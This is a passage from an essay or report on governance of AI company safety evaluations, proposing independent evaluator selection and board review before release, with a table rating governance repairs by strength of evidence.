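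Evaluating an AI model is much harder than measuring smoke, and there are too few qualified evaluators to assign them at random. But companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else choose evaluators from a list. A law requiring audits might also set up this arrangement. Until then, a board committee could choose the evaluators instead of management. This would go further than Anthropic's current arrangement, which gives its trust some say over reviewers.

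*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* warns that even a fully independent team will miss abilities that the public later finds. Longer assessments take up employees' time and can conflict with release dates. Assessment results would have more influence if the board's committee received them at the same time as the chief executive and before the decision, because a published report can't undo a release, even if it embarrasses the company.

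| Repair | Rung it mainly strengthens | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines of defence | Advisory group or responsible officer | Weak: widely used, but failed at British banks before 2008 |
| Internal audit reporting to the board | Board | Moderate: less misconduct where audit is better, but many auditors face pressure; none of it from AI companies |
| Written dissent and a direct line to the board | Evaluator and board | Limited: NASA's experience and small experiments |
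| Justifying the process before the outcome is known | Advisory group and chief executive | Moderate: many experiments, but a large forecasting study favoured judging accuracy |
| Safety cases with a named owner and a separate reviewer | Advisory group and chief executive | Mixed: long use in other industries, with failures such as the Nimrod; methods for AI are immature |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Evaluator | Promising but thin: a three-week pilot found real flaws |
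| Evaluators whom the company neither chooses nor pays | Evaluator and board | Strong for factory pollution, untested for AI |
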